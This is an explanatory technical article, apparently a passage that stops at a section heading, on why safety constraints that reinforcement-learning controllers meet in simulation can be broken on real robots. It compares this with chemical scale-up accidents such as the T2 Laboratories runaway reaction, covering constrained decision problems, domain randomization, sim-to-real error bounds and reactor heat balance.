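# Why safety constraints learned in simulation fail in physical systems, and what chemical scale-up teaches about testing them

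## What a learned safety constraint is and what chemical scale-up means

Engineers can train a controller for a robot, a vehicle or a chemical plant by trial and error in a simulator. They usually give it limits as well as a task, such as keeping a robot's joints away from their mechanical stops or keeping a reactor below a certain temperature. The controller may learn to respect a limit in the simulator and then break it on the real machine. Chemical engineers face a similar problem, because a reaction that behaves well in a laboratory flask can behave quite differently in a tank thousands of times larger.

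One example of a learned safety constraint comes from *SPiDR* (2025), in which As, Qu and colleagues trained a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, to walk and turn on command. The training took place entirely in simulation and included a limit that no joint should enter the outermost 25 percent of its range, because too much joint movement can make the robot's legs strike each other, which may bring it down or damage it. An example of chemical scale-up is the production of a gasoline additive at T2 Laboratories in Florida, whose plant later exploded. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), one of the company's owners ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor before production began in a vessel of 2,450 gallons (about 9,300 litres). In both cases, people had plenty of experience with a stand-in, either the simulation or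 the small reactor, but needed to know about the system itself.

### The constrained decision problem

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by scoring its actions. The controller tries an action, observes the result and receives a number, called the reward, which is higher the better the action served the task. Over many tries, it adjusts its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, so that its total reward tends to increase. In current work the policy is usually a neural network with thousands of parameters or more, and an engineer cannot tell from the parameters whether the policy respects a limit.

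A policy trained only to maximize reward may break a limit whenever doing so earns enough reward. Researchers therefore often track safety separately from reward. The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The table shows the framework's parts for the walking robot and for a chemical reactor. The reactor column follows an example in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025).

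| Part | Walking robot | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| State, $s$ | Joint angles, speed and tilt of the body | Temperature and concentration |
| Action, $a$ | Commands to the joint motors | Coolant flow, feed of reactant |
| Dynamics, $p$ | Probability of each next state, given state and action | The same |
| Reward, $r$ | High when the robot moves as commanded | High when the reactor is near its target state |
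| Cost, $c$ | 1 if any joint is in the outermost quarter of its range, otherwise 0 | High if the temperature passes its maximum, otherwise low or zero |

Two more numbers complete the problem. The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards and costs the later they arrive. The cost budget $d$ is the largest expected total cost that counts as safe. Writing $\pi$ for the policy and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over many runs, the task is

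$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among all policies whose expected discounted cost is at most $d$. The second half of the line is the safety constraint, and its subscript $p$ denotes the system's dynamics. The same policy has a different expected cost under different dynamics, so whether it satisfies the constraint depends on the system as well as the policy.

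A run of three steps shows the arithmetic. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose the robot keeps its joints clear of the limit at the first step and lets one stray at the second and third. The discounted cost is

$$0 + 0.9\times 1 + 0.9^2\times 1 = 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 .$$

This run exceeds the budget of $d = 1$, but the constraint applies to the average over runs. If half of all runs have the same cost as this one and the other half have zero cost, the expected cost is 0.855 and the policy satisfies the constraint.

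Algorithms commonly enforce the budget by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward and training the policy on the result. The weight rises while the expected cost is above $d$ and falls when the cost drops below $d$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say this kind of constraint is popular because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so the two can be combined into a single score that ordinary algorithms can handle.

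### Limits on average and limits at every moment

The convenient constraint may not be the one an engineer wants. Wachi and colleagues review seven ways of writing a safety constraint, and the budget on expected total cost is among the most lenient. At the strict end is the demand that the cost stay below a threshold $\xi$ at every step with probability 1:

$$\mathbb{P}\,[\,c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\,]=1\quad\text{for every } t .$$

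An average can stay within the limit even when some runs exceed it, as in the example above, where half did. Discounting also reduces the weight of later violations. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 500 counts about 0.007 times as much as one at the start, although a collision would do the same damage to a robot's leg at either time.

Whether this forgiveness is acceptable depends on what the cost stands for. The Go1's soft limit begins well before the end of the joint's travel, so a brief excursion uses up some margin but need not harm anything, and a budget for such excursions is reasonable. Exceeding a reactor's maximum temperature can be much more dangerous if the reaction is exothermic, meaning that it gives off heat. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), a leaflet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives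 the rule of thumb that the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C rise. A mixture 30 °C too hot therefore reacts, and produces heat, roughly eight times as fast. If the reaction heats itself faster than the equipment can cool it, it speeds up further, which is thermal runaway, and the operators have little time to correct it. The average cost over 1,000 batches can be very low even if one of them ends in a runaway.

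This is why process engineers usually need the limit to hold at every moment. Bloor and colleagues call the two kinds statistical safety and hard safety. They write that process applications typically require hard safety, both while the policy is learning and after deployment, and that constraints met in expectation are "typically insufficient for most engineering systems". In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) write that limits that apply at every step are among the most common in real applications, including driving and robot manipulation, and among the hardest to satisfy.

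Wachi and colleagues connect the two kinds of constraint with an inequality: the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps in it. So if a policy averages no more than 0.01 unsafe steps per run, without discounting, at most one run in a hundred contains a violation. Since costs are never negative, a budget of exactly zero would rule out violations, but As and colleagues note that the usual algorithms struggle to train a policy on a zero budget. Even methods designed for the every-step limit may not guarantee it in every run. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) aims to meet that limit in expectation, which leaves room for the occasional bad run. An engineer who is told that a controller "satisfies its safety constraint" should ask which kind of constraint it was.

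### Why policies learn in simulators, and what can differ on hardware

A policy trained by trial and error learns where a limit is largely by crossing it. This is harmless in a simulator, but on hardware (the physical system on which the policy finally runs) it can result in broken legs or worse.

Simulation is also cheap and fast. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that collecting the roughly 130,000 demonstrations in RT-1, a well-known robot data set, took 13 robots and 17 months. The same paper cites a walking policy that trained on thousands of simulated robots in parallel and was ready for flat ground in under four minutes. The Go1 policies took about an hour each on a single graphics card. Simulation also has a scientific advantage because, as *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) points out, simulated experiments can be repeated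 exactly, unlike physical ones.

Against all this, no simulator is perfect. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how the simulator and the hardware respond to the same action in the same state. Suppose the policy sends a given command to a knee motor at a given joint angle. In the simulator the motor delivers its full torque. On the robot the battery voltage has sagged under load, the torque is lower and the knee ends up somewhere else. Aljalbout and colleagues, who call this the reality gap, express the part that concerns motion as an average divergence between the two sets of dynamics,

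$$G_{\text{dyn}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D\big(p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,p_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big],$$

where $D$ is some measure of how far apart two probability distributions are and the average runs over the states and actions that occur on the real system. A second term does the same for the sensors. They keep this apart from the performance gap, the difference between what one particular policy scores in simulation and what it scores in reality. The two need not move together. A policy that tolerates the differences can perform well despite a large gap, while another may have earned its high simulated score by exploiting an error in the simulator.

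Distribution shift is a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. It can occur even when the simulator is flawless. For example, the Go1 policies trained on flat ground with speed commands drawn from fixed ranges, so a staircase or a command faster than any in training would be new to them. *Physical AI* (2026) also distinguishes a dynamics gap from a distribution gap, and argues that each needs its own remedy, so engineers have to identify which one they have before they change anything. That is sound advice, but the two are hard to separate in a running system. If a leg lands a little off because the dynamics differ, the next state may be one that training never visited, and the policy's next action may take the robot even further from the states it trained on.

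The most widely used remedy is domain randomization, which means training across many simulators whose physical parameters are drawn at random. Visual randomization varies lighting, textures and backgrounds. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) defines dynamics randomization as varying physical properties such as mass, joint friction and contact forces. This second kind matters for most physical limits. Engineers seldom know the true friction of a joint, but they can often name a plausible range, and a policy that copes with the whole range should be less sensitive to the true value.

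In the notation above, write $\xi$ for one draw of the parameters (no longer a threshold), $\hat p_\xi$ for the simulator with those parameters and $p^{*}$ for the hardware. Domain randomization then trains the policy to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\big]\le d,\qquad\text{while what matters is}\qquad C_{p^{*}}(\pi)\le d .$$

The budget on the left now applies to an average over simulators as well as runs. The quantity on the right does not appear in training.

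Some teams narrow the difference by continuing to train on real data. Others use zero-shot transfer, moving the policy straight from simulator to hardware without training it on hardware. He and Xu describe this as an adaptation budget of zero. It is a severe test of a safety constraint because the policy has to be within its limits the first time the robot moves.

### From flask to production reactor

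Many chemical processes run in batches. Operators follow a recipe that sets how much raw material to add to the reactor and when. The whole reaction takes place inside the vessel, which they empty before starting the next batch. A European Commission bulletin on runaway reactions (2016) describes the usual sequence for an exothermic batch, in which operators load the reactants at room temperature, heat them while stirring, hold them at the reaction temperature, then cool the vessel and empty it. A reaction that needs heat to start can still be dangerous, because many such reactions give off heat once they are under way.

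Scale-up means taking such a process from laboratory to production size, which changes its thermal behaviour even when the chemistry stays the same. The Health and Safety Executive explains that the heat a reaction produces grows with the volume of the mixture, while the heat the vessel can lose depends on its surface area. A vessel of the same shape with 9,300 times the volume is about 21 times as wide and as tall, so each litre has about one twenty-first of the cooling surface it had in the flask. Scale-up can also happen in a working plant, and the European Commission counts an increase in production as a change that calls for a new review of the hazards.

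Trying an unknown reaction in a full-size reactor is unsafe, so chemical companies look for hazards beforehand. They can measure the heat a small sample releases under conditions that imitate a large vessel, or have a team work through what might go wrong. They can also build a pilot plant, which is an intermediate-size plant for testing a process before full production.

A team about to put a learned policy on hardware is in a similar position, but a simulator contains only the physics that somebody programmed into it, whereas the flask contains the real chemicals, so an unexpected reaction can appear if the chemist reaches the right conditions. Some chemical checks may therefore carry over to learned controllers much better than others, and the team needs to know which of them would reveal that a constraint no longer holds. More hours in the same simulator would not reveal this, because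 they only measure $C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)$ more precisely.

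## How a reaction that seemed safe in the laboratory exploded at full scale

The 110 test batches at T2 Laboratories were much like extra hours in the same simulator. Each one added to what T2's chemist knew about the reaction in a one-litre vessel at its usual temperatures, but none showed how a vessel 9,300 times larger would hold its heat, or what the mixture would do if it became hotter than usual. Both gaps contributed to the explosion that destroyed the plant in 2007. Only a test could have revealed how the mixture behaved at untried temperatures, but a short calculation gives the change in heat loss.

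### Why a large vessel holds its heat

In many reactors the coolant, often water, flows through a jacket, which is an outer shell around the vessel. The temperature stays constant when the jacket removes heat as fast as the reaction produces it:

$$q(T)\,V = U A\,(T-T_c).$$

The left side is the heat generated per second, where $q(T)$ is the heat output of one litre of mixture at temperature $T$ and $V$ is the volume in litres. The right side is the heat removed per second, where $A$ is the area of jacket in contact with the mixture and $T_c$ is the coolant temperature. $U$, the heat transfer coefficient, is the number of watts that cross each square metre of wall for every kelvin (K) of difference between mixture and coolant. A difference of 1 K equals a difference of 1 °C.

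The size of the vessel enters through $A$ and $V$. Take a cylinder filled to a depth equal to its diameter $D$, with a jacket around the side and bottom. Its cooling surface per unit of volume is

$$\frac{A}{V}=\frac{\pi D^2+\pi D^2/4}{\pi D^3/4}=\frac{5}{D}.$$

Another shape would give a number other than 5, but the surface per litre would still fall as one over the vessel's length.

Knoechel and Wood's *Process Safety Scale-up Aspects of a Nitric Acid-Catalyzed Epichlorohydrin Hydrolysis Reaction* gives realistic figures for a glass-lined steel production vessel. It holds 7,250 litres of stirred mixture and has 15.1 m² of jacket, a $U$ of 300 W/m²K and a temperature difference of at most 50 K between mixture and coolant. The jacket can therefore remove up to 300 × 15.1 × 50 = 226,500 watts, or about 31 watts per litre. A one-litre vessel of the same shape has dimensions 19.4 times smaller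 and about 0.04 m² of jacket, so it can lose about 600 watts per litre.

This comparison assumes that both vessels have the same wall and the same temperature difference, that stirring keeps the mixture uniform, and that all the heat leaves through the jacket. Knoechel and Wood's figure of 300 is at the upper end of the range for glass-lined steel, so a production vessel may remove less than 31 watts. But many plants remove extra heat by boiling off solvent and condensing it. Etchells, in *Why Reactions Run Away*, puts the heat loss at 3 to 6 watts per kilogram per kelvin for ordinary laboratory glassware and about 0.5 for a 2,500-litre reactor. That ratio of 6 to 12 agrees only roughly with the 14 or so that geometry alone would predict for one-litre glassware, but the effect is clearly large.

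Etchells's figures also show how a dangerous reaction can look harmless in the laboratory. Suppose a reaction gives off 100 watts per kilogram at 175 °C, and the surroundings are at 25 °C. Glassware that loses 3 watts per kilogram per kelvin loses 450 watts per kilogram, so the chemist has to supply 350 watts per kilogram to keep the reaction at 175 °C. The 2,500-litre reactor loses only 75 watts per kilogram under the same conditions, so the same reaction needs cooling to stay at that temperature.

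### The point of no return

Slow cooling is dangerous because a reaction's heat output rises steeply with temperature. The usual formula is the Arrhenius equation,

$$q(T)=q(T_0)\,\exp\!\left[\frac{E_a}{R}\left(\frac{1}{T_0}-\frac{1}{T}\right)\right],$$

where $T_0$ is a reference temperature, $R$ is the gas constant, $E_a$ measures how sensitive the reaction is to temperature, and all temperatures are in kelvins above absolute zero. A doubling with every 10 K, the Health and Safety Executive's rule of thumb, is at the low end of the usual range, which ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a booklet from the Swiss chemical industry's expert commission for safety, gives as two to three times. Cooling responds much more weakly. If the mixture goes from 20 K above the coolant to 40 K above it, the jacket removes twice as much heat, but a reaction that doubles every 10 K produces four times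 as much.

The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov worked out the consequences in the 1920s. On a graph of heat against temperature, heat removal is a straight line and heat generation is a curve that bends upward, so the two may cross twice. IChemE's *Technical Process Safety Seminar*, a course from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, labels the lower crossing the stable point, because a mixture slightly hotter than that loses more heat than it makes and cools back down. The upper crossing is the point of no return. Above it, the mixture makes more heat than it loses, so the reaction keeps speeding up.

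A little algebra shows where the crossings lie. Let $b$ be the warming that multiplies the reaction rate by $e$ (about 2.72). It is 14.4 K for a reaction that doubles every 10 K and 9.1 K for one that triples. Let $\theta=(T-T_c)/b$ be the mixture's temperature above the coolant, measured in units of $b$. Over a modest range of temperature the Arrhenius curve is close to $q(T_c)\,e^{\theta}$, and the heat balance becomes

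$$\psi=\theta e^{-\theta},\qquad\text{where}\qquad \psi=\frac{V\,q(T_c)}{U A\,b}.$$

The quantity $\psi$, which engineers call the Semenov number, compares the heat generated with the capacity to remove it. The expression $\theta e^{-\theta}$ has a maximum of $1/e$, or about 0.37, at $\theta=1$. If $\psi$ is larger than this, no steady temperature exists and the mixture runs away. Even below that limit, the highest steady temperature is only $b$ above the coolant, which is about 14 K for a reaction whose rate doubles every 10 K.

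$\psi$ grows in proportion to the vessel's length because $V/A$ does. The table shows one reaction in three vessels of the same shape, with the same coolant and wall.

| Vessel | $\psi$ | Steady temperature | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 3.7 K above coolant | 37 K above coolant |
| 1.5 times as wide and tall (3.4 times the volume) | 0.3 | 7.1 K above coolant | 26 K above coolant |
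| Twice as wide and tall (8 times the volume) | 0.4 | None | Runs away from any temperature |

Someone watching the thermometer in the middle vessel would see a mixture 3 or 4 K warmer than before and might reasonably expect a few more degrees in the next vessel. With T2's scale factor of 21, the temperature rise in the laboratory could be even smaller. A one-litre vessel with $\psi=0.02$ would be 0.3 K warmer than its cooling bath, while a production vessel of the same shape would have a $\psi$ of 0.42, which is above the limit.

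Semenov's argument leaves out that a reaction uses up its ingredients, so a real batch may finish before it runs away. It also treats the cooling as fixed, whereas plants adjust it all the time. ESCIS notes that in a batch held at constant temperature, the heating and cooling controls keep the balance "artificially". This allows a reactor to run much more than 14 K hotter than its coolant, as long as the controls work.

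### From 110 test batches to Batch 175

T2 was a small solvent-blending firm in Jacksonville with two owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer. In 1998 a distributor of fuel additives asked them to consider making the octane booster MCMT (methylcyclopentadienyl manganese tricarbonyl). According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, both had worked in the chemical industry but neither with reactive processes, and they took two years to agree. The chemist then developed a process from old patents, which generally describe how to make a product but not the hazards involved.

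In the first step of the process, molten sodium reacts with liquid methylcyclopentadiene (MCPD) in a solvent, diglyme, giving off hydrogen and heat. The chemist ran his test batches to establish the chemistry and find the best yield. He reported that he never saw extreme heating. The one-litre vessel sometimes needed heat but never cooling, and its temperature never went above 380°F (193°C).

Production started on 9 January 2004 in a refurbished reactor from 1962. Batch 1 heated up unexpectedly in the first step, so the owners added cooling to that step. They kept changing the recipe between batches. Batch 5 had a runaway reaction, and Batch 10 also got hotter than they expected, though less so than Batch 5. On 24 May, after Batch 11, the engineer sent investors a memo declaring that the plant had started up successfully.

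In July 2005, at Batch 42, T2 increased the charge by a third and used the larger amount from then on. The Board found no record of any new analysis of the process. By December 2007 demand had grown, and the plant was running three batches a week.

The operator began heating Batch 175 at about 11 a.m. on 19 December. The Board thinks he followed the usual procedure, which was to start the stirrer once the sodium had melted, turn the heating off at about 300°F (149°C) and turn the cooling on at about 360°F (182°C). This time the temperature kept rising. At 1:23 p.m. he had a colleague telephone the owners to report a cooling problem, and the engineer came to the control room to help. Ten minutes after the call, the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds (640 kg) of TNT. The explosion killed the engineer and three other employees and injured 32 people,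 28 of whom worked at neighbouring businesses.

The Board judged contamination unlikely because the ingredients came from shipments that T2 had already used in successful batches. An overdose of sodium was also very unlikely, since operators loaded exactly one pallet of four drums per batch. The heating system could not have overpowered the cooling system, which had more than ten times its capacity. The remaining explanation was insufficient cooling, which fits the operator's report. Nobody could establish which part of the cooling system had failed.

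### Four causes at T2

The change in heat removal explains why the production reactor needed cooling when the test vessel did not. The owners had discovered this in Batch 1 and had cooled the reactor for almost four years, so the change alone does not explain the explosion. But the process now depended on its cooling system to stay safe, whereas the reaction in the one-litre vessel had been safe without one.

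The chemist also missed a second reaction because he had not tested at high enough temperatures. The Board's later laboratory tests showed that sodium reacts violently with diglyme above 390°F (199°C), but his tests had stopped at 380°F, about 6 K lower. More batches at the same temperatures would not have revealed this reaction, and neither would a perfect heat balance for the first one. A 1960 patent on a closely related process had already suggested that sodium and diglyme react slightly above T2's normal temperature.

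T2 also ran its process with very little temperature margin. *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading*, from the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable, gives a general rule that a batch should stay at least 100 °C below the temperature at which a known dangerous reaction begins. The Board puts T2's normal temperature at about 350 °F (177 °C), only 22 °C below the temperature at which its dangerous reaction began, and the Roundtable says the plant regularly reached about 190 °C.

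The 390°F threshold is also less definite than it looks. Etchells warns that the temperature at which a runaway begins depends on scale and time, and describes a material that decomposed at 270 to 299 °C in published laboratory tests but would do so at 153 °C in a plant vessel. A large vessel loses so little heat that even a slow reaction can warm it. The test method also affects the result. Knoechel and Wood measured the first signs of decomposition at 112 to 153 °C in samples of a single mixture heated at different rates.

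The cooling system was the third weakness, because a single fault could disable it. City water entered the jacket through one control valve, boiled there and left as steam. A stuck valve, a blocked pipe, mineral scale or a wrong temperature reading could each have left the reactor too hot. Employees told the Board that T2 ran cooling parts until they broke, and the drain valve had already failed at least once. The site had a second source of water, but the operator could not switch to it quickly. Earlier written procedures included an instruction to open the water valves fully if cooling failed, but the version in use in 2007 did not.

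T2 also had warnings that it did not follow up. After each surprise the owners changed the recipe and carried on, so they never ran the same recipe twice to find out what had caused the heating. Batch 5 showed that the first step could run away in that reactor, but they did not stop to investigate. Employees came to expect that the engineer could bring an overheating batch under control, so they called him on the day of the explosion. A design consultant had also advised a HAZOP, a structured team review of what could go wrong, but the Board found no evidence that T2 held one.

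### Morton and Synthron

On 8 April 1998, a runaway reaction at Morton International's plant in Paterson, New Jersey, blew the hatch off a 2,000-gallon vessel used to make a yellow fuel dye and injured nine workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident* describes two reactions, similar to the pair at T2. The plant ran the reaction that made the dye at up to about 150 °C, and the dye began to decompose at 195 °C. Unlike T2, Morton had discovered the second reaction before the accident. Researchers at its English laboratory recommended further tests and emergency equipment in 1989, but Morton followed neither recommendation. The warnings were in the plant's files, but the operators and supervisors did not know that the dye could decompose dangerously.

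Morton had also made the heat harder to control. Its researchers had added one ingredient in four portions and let the reaction die down after each. The plant put everything in at the start, which reduced workers' exposure to that ingredient but left all the reactants available for a runaway reaction at once. In 1996 the plant moved from 1,000-gallon to 2,000-gallon vessels and increased the batch by 9 percent, leaving about 10 percent less cooling surface per gallon. Five of the 25 batches made before this change had overheated, compared with three of the six made afterward.

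Those numbers are too small to show that the larger vessel caused the high temperatures, since chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six. But eight hot batches out of 31 should have worried managers. The operators wrote "cooling water of no use" on the record for Batch 28. Supervisors regarded high temperatures as a threat to dye quality, and nobody investigated.

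Synthron, a maker of paint additives in Morganton, North Carolina, scaled up a recipe without changing the reactor. A customer had ordered 12 percent more than a normal batch, and the plant superintendent decided to make it all at once. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007) reports that he put almost all of the extra monomer, the main reactive ingredient, into the first stage of the reaction. Together with a change of solvent, this put 45 percent more monomer in the reactor at the start and raised the mixture's boiling point by almost 5 °C. If the reaction rate doubles every 10 °C, the hotter mixture would react about 1.4 times as fast, and with 1.45 times as much monomer it would release heat about twice as fast. The Board's laboratory measurements showed that peak heat output was at least 2.3 times as high.

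Synthron cooled this reaction by condensing the solvent vapour that boiled off. Thirty years of mineral deposits and rust had probably reduced the condenser's capacity by at least a quarter, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had ever cleaned its water side. On 31 January 2006 vapour escaped from the reactor and exploded, killing one worker and injuring 14. An earlier manager had set batch sizes by trial and error, making them gradually larger until the condenser was close to its limit, but that limit held only for the recipe and the condenser's condition at the time.

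| | T2 | Morton | Synthron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in scale | 1 litre to 9,300, then a third more per batch | Vessel twice the size, 9 percent more per batch | 12 percent more product in the same vessel |
| Effect on the heat balance | About 21 times less surface per litre | 10 percent less cooling surface per gallon | At least 2.3 times the peak heat output |
| Second, hotter reaction | Owners probably unaware of it | Researchers knew, operators did not | Not part of the Board's explanation |
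| Cooling | Open to single faults | Too weak to control the reaction | Fouled condenser |
| Earlier overheating | 3 of the first 10 batches | 8 of 31 batches | None described |

All three accidents had two causes in common. The company had not properly compared the heat its reaction could produce with the heat its equipment could remove, and it had made its batches larger without an effective review of the hazards. Only the T2 and Morton accidents also involved unheeded overheating and a second reaction. The Board chose which accidents to investigate, so these three are not a fair sample of the industry. The European Commission looked at 90 runaway accidents and found that at least seven plants had no procedure for reviewing changes and that six had trained their operators too little in the hazards. These counts are probably too low, because accident reports often leave out such details.

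Some companies still fail to recognize the hazards of their reactions. Insurance Journal's *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says* (2026) covers the Board's findings on a 2024 explosion that killed two workers in Louisville. That accident did not involve scale-up, but the company had also failed to recognize what its reaction could do.

### Why engineers cannot scale everything in proportion

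Gyenes and Carson write in *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories* that scale-up can succeed if engineers understand the reaction's speed, its heat and the mixing in the vessel. Similarity analysis shows why a large vessel normally cannot reproduce all three exactly as they were in the small one.

The method uses dimensionless numbers (ratios whose units cancel out), such as the Semenov number $\psi$. Two vessels of the same shape behave alike, whatever their size, if every relevant ratio is the same in both. Aircraft designers rely on the same principle when they test a small model in a wind tunnel.

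Stirring brings in two more of these ratios. The Damköhler number compares the rate of reaction with the rate of mixing:

$$\mathrm{Da}=\frac{\text{time needed for mixing}}{\text{time needed for reaction}}.$$

If mixing is much faster than the reaction, the stirrer blends the ingredients before they have reacted much. If it is much slower, the ingredients react wherever they first meet, which can create hot spots. The Reynolds number, $\mathrm{Re}=\rho N D^2/\mu$, compares inertial forces in the liquid with viscous forces and indicates how turbulent the flow is, where $N$ is the stirrer's speed in turns per second, $D$ is its diameter, $\rho$ is the liquid's density and $\mu$ is its viscosity.

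In turbulent flow, mixing takes a roughly fixed number of turns of the stirrer, so the large stirrer must turn as fast as the small one to keep Da constant for the same reaction. But keeping Re constant with the same liquid requires the stirrer's speed $N$ to be inversely proportional to the square of its diameter $D$, so no single speed keeps both constant. The power needed per litre grows as $N^3D^2$, which also limits how fast a large stirrer can turn in practice. The table gives the options for a vessel 21 times as wide and tall, as at T2.

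| What stays constant | Stirrer speed | Mixing time | Power per litre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da | Unchanged | Unchanged | 441 times higher |
| Power per litre | 7.6 times slower | 7.6 times longer | Unchanged |
| Re | 441 times slower | 441 times longer | About 190,000 times lower |

A stirrer with 441 times the power per litre is impractical, so the large vessel will mix more slowly. In a process like T2's, slower mixing affects the chemistry as well as the temperature, because the molten sodium had to come into contact with the MCPD, and the Board notes that mixing sped up the reaction.

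The heat problem remains even with perfect mixing, because $\psi$ also rises by a factor of 21. Better walls would raise $U$ only about threefold. Knoechel and Wood list values from 300 for glass-lined steel to 1,000 for stainless steel, and their acidic mixture ruled out stainless steel. Engineers therefore decide which ratios matter most for safety and change the process to keep those within bounds.

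In the laboratory, for example, Knoechel and Wood could add their reactive ingredient, epichlorohydrin, in 21 minutes. For the 7,250-litre mixture in a glass-lined steel vessel, they recommend at least two hours, so that the jacket can remove the heat as the reaction produces it. Slow feeding also leaves less unreacted material in the vessel. If the cooling failed when all the epichlorohydrin had been added but none had reacted, the mixture could heat itself from 80 °C to 141 °C, and above 115 °C an unwanted decomposition would run away within a day. With the slow feed, the mixture would reach only 86 °C if the feed stopped when the cooling failed. Morton had made the opposite change when it stopped adding its ingredient in portions.

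This analysis covers only the reactions included in the equations. T2's owners could have estimated $\psi$ for the intended reaction before Batch 1 and learned that the large reactor would need cooling. But that estimate would have left out the reaction between sodium and the solvent, because the owners probably did not know about it.

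## Why a constraint met in simulation can be broken on hardware

An engineer who trains a policy in simulation can leave out an effect that matters, as T2's owners did. Domain randomization keeps a policy's average cost over many simulators within the budget. But when As and colleagues moved policies trained this way onto a small race car and the Go1, the policies far exceeded the budget they had met in simulation on both machines. At least five mechanisms can cause this, and several can operate at once.

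### Averaging over simulated worlds

Suppose an engineer trains a walking robot on two simulated surfaces, carpet and wet tile, with a cost budget of 10. The trained policy has an expected cost of 4 on carpet and 14 on tile. The average is 9, so the policy satisfies the constraint. In a kitchen with wet tile, however, the robot's expected cost is 14, which is 40 percent over the budget. The simulator predicted this cost correctly, but the constraint applied only to the average across both surfaces.

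A limit on the average cost gives some protection, because costs cannot be negative. If the average is at most 10, no more than half of the simulators can have a cost of 20 or more, and no more than a tenth can have a cost of 100 or more. But a policy with zero cost in nine simulators out of ten and a cost of 100 in the tenth would still meet the limit.

Applying the budget to the worst simulator instead of the average works for two surfaces, though the robot may have to walk more slowly on both. With many parameters, the engineer may rarely draw the worst combination. Suppose the robot is unsafe only when friction, battery voltage and payload are each in the worst 5 percent of their ranges. If the engineer draws them independently, about one simulator in 8,000 has all three in that worst 5 percent, and even a cost of 1,000 in that simulator would raise the average by only about 0.1.

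### Small errors that add up

A constraint met in simulation can also be broken on hardware when the simulator's dynamics are only slightly inaccurate. Each error leaves the robot in a slightly different state from the one the simulator predicted, and the next step starts from there. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how small early errors in long manipulation tasks can compound and appear only later, as a physical safety failure.

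Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) prove in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* that the mismatch between two models over a whole run is at most the sum of the mismatches at its steps. The mismatch is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any one event. If it is 0.001 per step, it could reach 0.5 over 500 steps, and a violation with a probability of 1 percent in simulation could have a probability of up to 51 percent on hardware. This is the worst case, since feedback often corrects an error before the next one arrives.

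As and colleagues give a similar bound for the expected cost:

$$C_{p^{*}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D(\pi).$$

The first term on the right is the simulated cost, which training keeps within the budget. $\bar D(\pi)$ is the discrepancy between the simulated and real dynamics, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. For each state and action, the discrepancy is the smallest average distance that the simulator's predicted next states would have to move to match the real ones. $L$ is the most that the expected future cost on hardware can change per unit change in the state.

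The factor $\gamma L/(1-\gamma)$ comes from adding up the errors. If the simulator puts the robot a distance $D$ from where it would really be, the expected future cost from that point is wrong by at most $LD$. This cost begins one step later, so it is discounted by $\gamma$. A similar error can occur at every step, and the discounted sum $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$ equals $1/(1-\gamma)$.

With $\gamma=0.9$, $L=2$ and a mean discrepancy of 0.1, the second term is

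$$\frac{0.9\times 2}{1-0.9}\times 0.1=18\times 0.1=1.8 .$$

A policy with a simulated cost of 9 could therefore have a cost of up to 10.8 on hardware, so the simulated result no longer guarantees that the policy stays within a budget of 10. The real cost may still be 9 or less, but the engineer would have to bring the simulated cost down to 8.2 to restore the guarantee. The second term grows quickly as later costs count for more. With $\gamma=0.99$ and the same $L$ and discrepancy, it is 19.8.

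An engineer cannot find the discrepancy from simulation alone. Two robots of the same model, one new and one with a worn knee, differ from the simulator in different ways, but the simulator's output is the same for both, so no calculation on that output can give the right discrepancy for both. $L$ cannot be found from simulation alone either, because it concerns future costs on hardware. The method of As and colleagues instead uses the disagreement among the randomized simulators, which is reasonable if the real robot resembles them. But if the simulators all leave out the same effect, they can agree closely and all be wrong.

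Data from the real system avoid this problem. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, test a new policy using real runs of an older, safe policy. If the simulator is poor, the test needs more real data, but the guarantee is not weakened.

### Effects that the simulator leaves out

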